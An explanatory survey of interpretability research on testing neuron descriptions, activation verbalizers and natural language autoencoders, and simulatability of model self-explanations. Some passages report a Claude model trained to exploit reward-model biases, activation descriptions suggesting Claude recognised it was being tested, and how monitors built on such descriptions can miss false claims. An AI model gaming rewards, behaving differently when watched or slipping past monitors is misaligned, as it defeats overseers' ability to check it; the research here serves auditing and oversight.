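Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each dataset's most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten sentences in one dataset are often neighbors that share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another recorded 23 in 40 sets.

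There is also some evidence for stable meanings. The researchers sorted each dataset by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths, and checked whether a word became steadily more common across the fifths. This happened in all four datasets for 0.8 percent of the neuron-word pairs, far more than the roughly 1 in 200 million expected if the order of the fifths were random.

A neuron's top ten sentences in one dataset may also activate it only weakly compared with its top ten in another. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in just 38 percent of comparisons between datasets. If the model hardly uses weak activations, some of the conflicting patterns might not count against the descriptions. Researchers argued about this again in 2026.

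### Testing the best descriptions of 2023

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They avoided the near-miss problem by looking for both kinds of error directly. They tested precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. They tested recall by searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid.

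The descriptions averaged 0.64 precision, 0.50 recall and 0.56 F1. Pairing descriptions with the wrong neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the descriptions contained information about their neurons. But a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" and inactive on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These results look somewhat worse than they are, for two reasons. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, but a score of 0.8 was meant to show only that a description accounted for most of the strongest activity. They also found almost no relation between the old scores and F1 (correlation −0.1), but every description in the sample had already scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little and a relation would have been hard to detect. The descriptions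 are also vague. More than 30 percent of the whole published set contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" should include tomatoes.

Huang and colleagues next tested whether the model uses the described neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. If some neurons represent the year, then running the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons set to their values from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran interchange interventions like this on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. For each concept, they changed the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions that mentioned it, and compared the effect with changing the same number of random neurons.

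On most tasks, the described neurons did about as badly as the random ones, though they did better on numbers. Neurons picked because their activations matched the concept on the test inputs had much larger effects on every task. In the first layer, the 20 percent with the closest match accounted for 80 percent of the effect. These neurons had an unfair advantage because they were picked using the test inputs, but the result shows that the layers contained neurons with the right effects that the descriptions had failed to identify. Even so, Huang and colleagues never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, and they concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong units to describe.

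The two tests can also disagree because a description of what activates a neuron doesn't tell us what effect the neuron has. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on periods, which might signal to later layers that a capital letter is likely or might be used to count sentences. EleutherAI found a feature that made the model more likely to produce "she" and "her", an effect that is easy to describe. But the feature was active on an unrelated jumble of function words and punctuation, so no description of its inputs would have scored well.

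### Are neurons interpretable after all?

Partly because of results like these, many researchers gave up on neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this had been a mistake. Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project on describing neurons, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The 2023 project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative, and each may have its own job.)

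Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs grew out of its main one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far down the range of activations you look. The 90 percent and 1.7 percent figures are therefore hard to compare, since the standard changed along with the model and the tools.

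The companion study contains more direct tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write descriptions of them. They report three main results:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
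- After removing a neuron, they replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- From the descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least informative because it uses random text for comparison, and the description "the word 'stop'" would score above 95 percent on the invented counts. The second is much stronger evidence because it tests whether the predictions are good enough for the rest of the network to use. Huang and colleagues found nothing comparable in 2023. The third result is some evidence of precision, since text that merely contains "stop" will often fail to activate a neuron that activates only on "don't stop". But if the model could try several times and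 keep the best attempt, the result doesn't show that most text fitting a description would activate the neuron.

The descriptions are most accurate for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this emphasis by showing that weak activations contribute little. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent in the parts of the network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found nearly the opposite in vision models, where a neuron's highest activations accounted for very little of its effect and lower ones often came from very different inputs. These findings may be compatible, since one study's "highest" range could be narrower than the other's. A small average increase in error could also hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

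In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from. People study the insides of models largely to anticipate surprising behavior, and an explanation that works on familiar text may be least reliable in those surprising cases. The writer suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, strange tokens known to cause erratic behavior, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The writer also argues that an explanation should be more informative than the prompt.

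The BERT results show that this worry is reasonable, but the post reports no experiments, so we don't know whether the new descriptions would fail on such text. Newly written passages did produce record activations, which is some evidence that the descriptions work beyond the corpus. But those passages were written to fit the descriptions, and a jailbreak prompt might activate the same neuron for a reason that no description covers.

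The choice of model could matter as much as the choice of text. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a 2026 study of twelve models, found that units in such models tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when the router uses few experts at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) suggests that some of this selectivity comes from how the router sorts tokens. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, all the neurons there will seem to be about code. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is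 being routed. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for models with and without experts.

inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had an accurate description, a person would have a lot of reading to do for a single token.

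Other research supports using neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated a case study that had used learned features and got similar results with plain neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest getting around the dependence on datasets by describing what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so a new dataset can change when and how strongly the neuron activates but not the list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes "John" on two prompts with little else in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and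 Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons as detectors of harmful text, a task where a misleading description would lead to a bad choice of neuron. The researchers chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them, their automated descriptions and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

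## Do text translations of activations report the model's state or restate its input?

A description of a neuron has to cover every text the neuron might process. Researchers have also built tools that describe a single activation, so each token a model reads can have its own description. For a model halfway through a poem, the description might be "planning to end the next line with 'rabbit'".

The model that writes these descriptions is called a verbalizer, and the model whose activations it describes is the target. They are often copies of the same model. Researchers run the target on a text, copy its activations at some layer, and insert them into the verbalizer as it processes a prompt such as "What is the name of the city?". In Patchscopes, one of the earlier methods, the verbalizer needs no special training if it is a copy of the target. In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), researchers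 train the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers.

An activation depends on the target's input text and often contains enough information to reconstruct much of it. A verbalizer could therefore infer from the activation that the text is about France and answer "the euro" using what it learned in its own training. The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the target had represented the euro, and anyone with the text could have given it.

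### Answering without the activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) by removing the activations. They call information privileged if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They used six tasks from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. Normally, the target model reads the text, and the verbalizer receives the activations and a question. In the control, an ordinary copy of the model received only the text and the question.

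The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six tasks, for two small open models. Each served as both target and verbalizer.

| What the answering model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT can't have ignored the activations, because it had no other way to find out which country or athlete the question was about. But a verbalizer that reads only the subject's name from the activations, and supplies the rest itself, would do just as well on these tasks as one that reads the target's knowledge. (LIT did beat the text-only control on both athlete tasks with Llama, by 7 or 8 points.)

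Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the target's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token at one layer, average accuracy was again 0.64. The reconstructed text evidently keeps nearly all the information these tasks require.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers invented people, wrote biographies of them, and trained only the target on the biographies. In the first version, each person's attributes fit what the name suggests about their background. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up all the names and attributes. When asked for a person's country, LIT was right 72 percent of the time in the first version and 3 percent in the second. In the third, neither LIT nor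 Patchscopes answered any question correctly, although the target had learned the facts.

They then reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target hadn't. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero, but the two methods scored between 0.12 and 0.50, depending on the attribute. Luck may explain part of these scores, especially for Patchscopes, which makes one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and is marked correct if any attempt is right.

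The zeros may also mean that the facts are hard to read from these activations by any method. On a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple probe trained directly on the activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. Li and colleagues conclude that descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's knowledge more than the target's, and that evaluations should use facts known only to the target. Their experiments used only small models. They still consider verbalizers promising.

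### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Training a verbalizer on questions and answers works only where researchers already know what an activation contains. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced a method that doesn't need this knowledge. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained as follows:

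1. Run the target on a large collection of text, take activations from one of its middle or later layers, and scale each one to length 1.
2. Give an activation h to the verbalizer, which writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to a reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two.
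5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. A copy has not been trained to read activations this way, so the researchers first give both models a warm start. Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

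The result is reported as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing this average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

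This objective doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose all activations came from texts about either tax law or football. The verbalizer could describe every tax text as "football" and every football text as "tax law". The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, so it would learn to turn "football" into the tax activation, and the FVE would be the same as with true descriptions.

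The objective doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the final NLAs, because the FVE dropped only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the words, but not that the descriptions are true. Paraphrasing and translation preserve false claims too, so the swapped descriptions would pass the same test.

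A verbalizer could also get a high FVE by quoting the input. The NLAs do this to some extent, but they can't copy everything because the training texts were longer than the descriptions could be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used tasks such as inferring facts about a user to measure how informative the descriptions were, and scores improved during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tasks, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other.

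### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions used for the warm start.

They first added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, that theme nearly disappeared too.

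Next, they told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. After the NLAs were trained, another Claude model checked their claims about 1,000 new texts. A claim counts as "plausible" if it is true of the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
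|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the normal NLA on FVE, even though more than 99 percent of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's claims became less plausible as its FVE improved.

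The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that a few true details may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token contributes far more to the reconstruction than the rest of the description. When the researchers trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the score can apparently come from restating the word the target has just read.

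The other possible reason is that the false claims vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn, as in the example of tax law and football. One test passage about strength training broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". The NLA with the false start wrongly described the passage as about a book, but mentioned exercise and quoted the fragment "exer". A reconstructor could learn what such errors usually stand for.

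The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did. Its normal NLA was also unusually inaccurate. An NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, made claims that were plausible 64 percent of the time for a text's theme, 28 percent for particular people or things, and 24 percent for details. We don't know whether an NLA for a model of that size could recover as well from a false start. But the Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of the Qwen NLAs, so FVE is a poor guide to how many claims are true.

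### Identifying an activation and describing it

Later tests found that NLA descriptions can contain a lot of information about a text even when most of their claims are false or unsupported. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured informativeness and accuracy separately. One judge model saw only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. Another saw both the description and the text, and checked each claim against the text. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the first judge picked correctly 97 to 99 percent of the time, but the second found 76 to 93 percent of the claims unsupported or contradicted.

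In one example, the text gave a singer's stage name and said that his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader could tell from them that the text was about somebody's real name, and perhaps that the name contained "ell".

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models. As FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful for telling similar texts apart, but unsupported claims and writing defects also became more common. So the training adds both information and false details.

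A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the target model. If a model has planned a rhyme that it hasn't written yet, a correct description of the plan will mention a word that isn't in the text. Lek and colleagues note that their measure tests whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim describes the model's computation. This makes verbalizers harder to evaluate, because the easiest claims to check are the ones that restate the input.

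They also show that FVE can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description correctly says "horizontal", which rules out two of the four directions. Right and left average out to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If that copy is about equally close to "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" helps the reconstructor choose between them. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, with fewer writing defects and a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

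In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether a scoring model could still match a description to its activation when one claim was false. The model chose from 40 activations, so guessing would succeed 2.5 percent of the time. It chose correctly 95.0 percent of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9 percent with one claim made false. Changing one token moved the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real activation, so the reconstructor's own error can easily hide a change that small.

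*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes sufficient descriptions from faithful ones. A description is sufficient if it lets the reconstructor find the activation, and faithful if what it says about the activation is true. One clause can identify the activation while the next says something false about its role, and the false clause lowers the score little or not at all. The swapped labels for tax law and football are an extreme case because they are perfectly sufficient and always false.

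Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims reliably. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the same kind of drop in reconstruction quality to measure how well a claim is grounded in the activation, but doesn't treat it as evidence that the claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

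### Evidence that descriptions go beyond the input

The best evidence for NLAs comes from experiments that don't depend on FVE. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with a line that mentions a starving rabbit. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. This alone doesn't show that Claude planned the rhyme, since anyone who reads about a carrot and needs a rhyme for "grab it" might think of a rabbit.

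So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. They then added it to Claude's activation h at that point in the poem:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, Claude stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

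Δ might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude was planning. The researchers addressed this in another experiment, where a user asked for an odd number but the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded. Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

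These experiments support the parts of a description that the researchers edited, but other parts may still be false. For example, the description that mentioned the rabbit also included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before Claude wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. The descriptions had led to a hypothesis that nobody could have inferred from the prompt alone, and the training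 data confirmed it independently of the NLA.

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and AI auditors had to find their common cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

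This doesn't quite show that the information was in the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights held the same information, and Li and colleagues had shown that verbalizers can report facts stored only in their own weights. That may not matter much for an audit, because a secret is worth finding wherever the verbalizer gets it from. It matters if we want to know whether the model's activations represented reward models when it added the chocolate.

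A similar question arises when NLA descriptions suggest that Claude recognizes it is being tested. The descriptions showed signs of this in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, though Claude never mentioned it, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The verbalizer might detect that a text looks like a test even if the target hasn't. To check, the researchers kept the prompts the same and shifted Claude's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. The signs became more common with shifts toward that direction and less common with shifts away from it. This is hard to explain if the verbalizer only restates the prompt, although the shifts may also have changed Claude's responses, which the verbalizer was partly reading.

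A less favorable result came in August 2026, when *Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, and Lek and colleagues list NLAs among those tested. The agent could already see the original prompt, so a description could help only if it added information beyond the prompt.

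Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and looking for independent evidence before trusting them. By December 2026, the company was monitoring its deployed models with systems built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers such translation tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

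## Can a reader use an explanation to predict the model on changed inputs?

Another way to test an explanation is to give it to a reader and see whether the reader can predict the model's output. Researchers call this simulatability. The reader, or simulator, can be a person or another model. The test is popular for explanations of single answers, such as a list of the words that mattered most or a model's own account of why it gave that answer. The results can be badly misleading if the reader has to predict the same answer that the explanation is about.

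### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and explains that "the review is positive because the writer enjoyed the film". A reader can predict the model's answer from this explanation, but only because the explanation states the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, made an early attempt to correct for this. They used small language models that answered questions and explained their answers, and trained another model as the simulator. For each example, the simulator predicted the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it was right from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated

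gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

separately for the leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two:

LAS = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the simulator gets 60 answers right from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it gets 12 right without the explanation and 10 with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 72 to 90 percent, but LAS is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points because it weights the two groups equally.

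The adjustment made a large difference. On commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3 percent of one model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1 percent of people's answers when given theirs. But the model's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for people.

A good explanation often makes the answer obvious, so a leak isn't necessarily a fault. Hase and colleagues estimated that 85 percent of the human explanations leaked on the commonsense questions, and 97 percent on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Within the leaking group, the simulator may still improve only because the explanation names the answer. Averaging the two groups limits how much this can raise the score but doesn't eliminate the effect.

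### When the choice of words is a code

Leaks are harder to notice when an explanation consists only of highlighted words from the input. Suppose a network classifies 100 film reviews, 50 as positive and 50 as negative, and every review contains both "the" and "a". A highlighting method marks "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. Neither word is evidence of anything, but the choice between them reveals the answer:

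P(positive | the review contains "the") = 0.5

P(positive | "the" is highlighted) = 1

After a few examples, a reader could predict every answer from the highlighted word. Testing on held-out reviews wouldn't reveal this problem, because the method would compute the network's answer to each new review and highlight the matching word.

Training can unintentionally produce an explanation method that encodes the answer in its choice of inputs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks out parts of the input, and a predictor has to give the answer from those parts. The selector can do well by solving the task itself and using its choice of parts to pass the answer to the predictor. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified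 96.0 percent of the digits. The value of one pixel carries very little information about a digit, but the selector can choose among 784 pixel positions, more than enough to signal which of ten digits the image shows.

To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor on randomly chosen pixels, so that it couldn't learn the selector's code. When they gave this predictor the pixels that L2X had selected, its accuracy was 11.4 percent, about what you would expect from guessing. They call this evaluation EVAL-X. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections in the same way, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 percent. (These experiments used the true digit as the answer, but the same problem can arise when the answer is a network's output.)

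Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a formal definition. An explanation encodes the answer if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(answer | selected values, and the fact that the method selected them) ≠ P(answer | selected values)

An explanation can highlight a relevant word and still leave out other relevant text. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3 on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Some reviews ended with "That is it" and others with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They told the model to predict the sentiment and select every word it had relied on. Llama selected only "hollow" in the ordinary version and only "resplendent" in the swapped one. On more than 70 percent of the data, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the final sentence,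 which determined which adjective that was.

To see why this is encoding, suppose half of the reviews are reversed and each adjective is equally likely to be good or bad. If we know only that the word in the film's position is "hollow", the chance of a negative review is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If we also know that Llama selected "hollow", the review can't be reversed, so the chance is 1. We can therefore infer from the selection how the review ended, although the explanation doesn't show the ending.

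Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for this hidden information:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × information that the selection adds about the answer

The information is what the selection adds beyond the selected values. With a large enough α, STRIPE-X scores every explanation that encodes below every one that doesn't. EVAL-X alone doesn't guarantee this. On pictures of cats and dogs, EVAL-X scored two encoding explanations above one that always showed the same quarter of the picture, whereas STRIPE-X scored the fixed quarter above both. Always showing the same quarter is hardly a good explanation, so avoiding encoding is only a minimum requirement. Both scores also depend on trained models whose estimates may be wrong, and STRIPE-X had not yet been extended to free-text explanations.

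Later work hasn't always taken this problem into account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measures simulatability by training one model with highlighted words and another without them, then comparing how well they predict the original model. It assumes that the highlighted words contain no additional information, but a model trained on many highlighted examples could learn a code. Many studies of language models instead change the input and test whether a reader can predict the model's new answer, not the one that was explained.

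### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this approach counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. An explanation that only restates the first answer doesn't help the reader predict the answer about penguins.

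GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues had language models write altered questions related to each explanation, and asked readers to infer the model's answers where they could. They measured two things:

precision = share of inferred answers that match the model's actual answers

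generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the questions that readers could answer

Suppose a reader can infer answers to six out of ten altered questions, and the model gives five of those answers. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83, because the other four questions don't count. Generality is higher when the questions are less similar, and one measure of similarity is the share of words that two questions have in common. If we ignore the word "can", "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. A set of questions that all ask about birds flying would score lower on generality than a more varied set.

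The researchers compared explanations that the models wrote before answering with ones written afterward. The table shows average precision in percent.

| Task | When the model explained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions of fact | Before answering | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| | After answering | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | Before answering | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| | After answering | 85.2 | 91.5 |

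Writing the reasoning before the answer instead of after it made no consistent difference to how well readers could predict the model. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations more predictive. The test could detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify an answer it hadn't chosen, precision dropped from 83.4 to 38.2 percent.

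These figures don't measure how much the explanations helped. Readers might have predicted many of the answers from the original question and answer alone, especially when the only options were yes and no. In later studies, readers therefore made each prediction both with and without the explanation.

### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 31 points on average, but a stronger model's by only about 15, since the stronger model could already predict more answers without them. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

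Some of the improvement may come from readers being more willing to guess. On questions with added background facts, the weaker model was right only 40.5 percent of the time without an explanation, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The model could decline to predict an answer, and probably did so often.

The strongest evidence in favor comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most were real records, such as descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, and the two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two features. A model judged the first case and explained its judgment, and five other models predicted its judgment of the second. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

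NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 4 to 11 points.

For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

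Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a single run is weak evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the score of a reader who always predicted a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this reader would reach an NSG of 78 percent, compared with the actual 36 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

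Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps predict its behavior because the model has information about itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
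| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the substitutes, written by models with no access to the original model's internal states, helped readers 88 to 95 percent as much. Most of the benefit apparently comes from what a capable model can work out from the question and the answer.

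Results are worse when models have to find the point where their own answers change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which Mayne also led, asked models to edit an input to change their answer. The ideal edit is the smallest one that does this. By default, the models made edits that changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. Smaller edits more often failed to change it. The models didn't predict on their own how they would answer the edited input, and telling them to do so didn't significantly improve the results.

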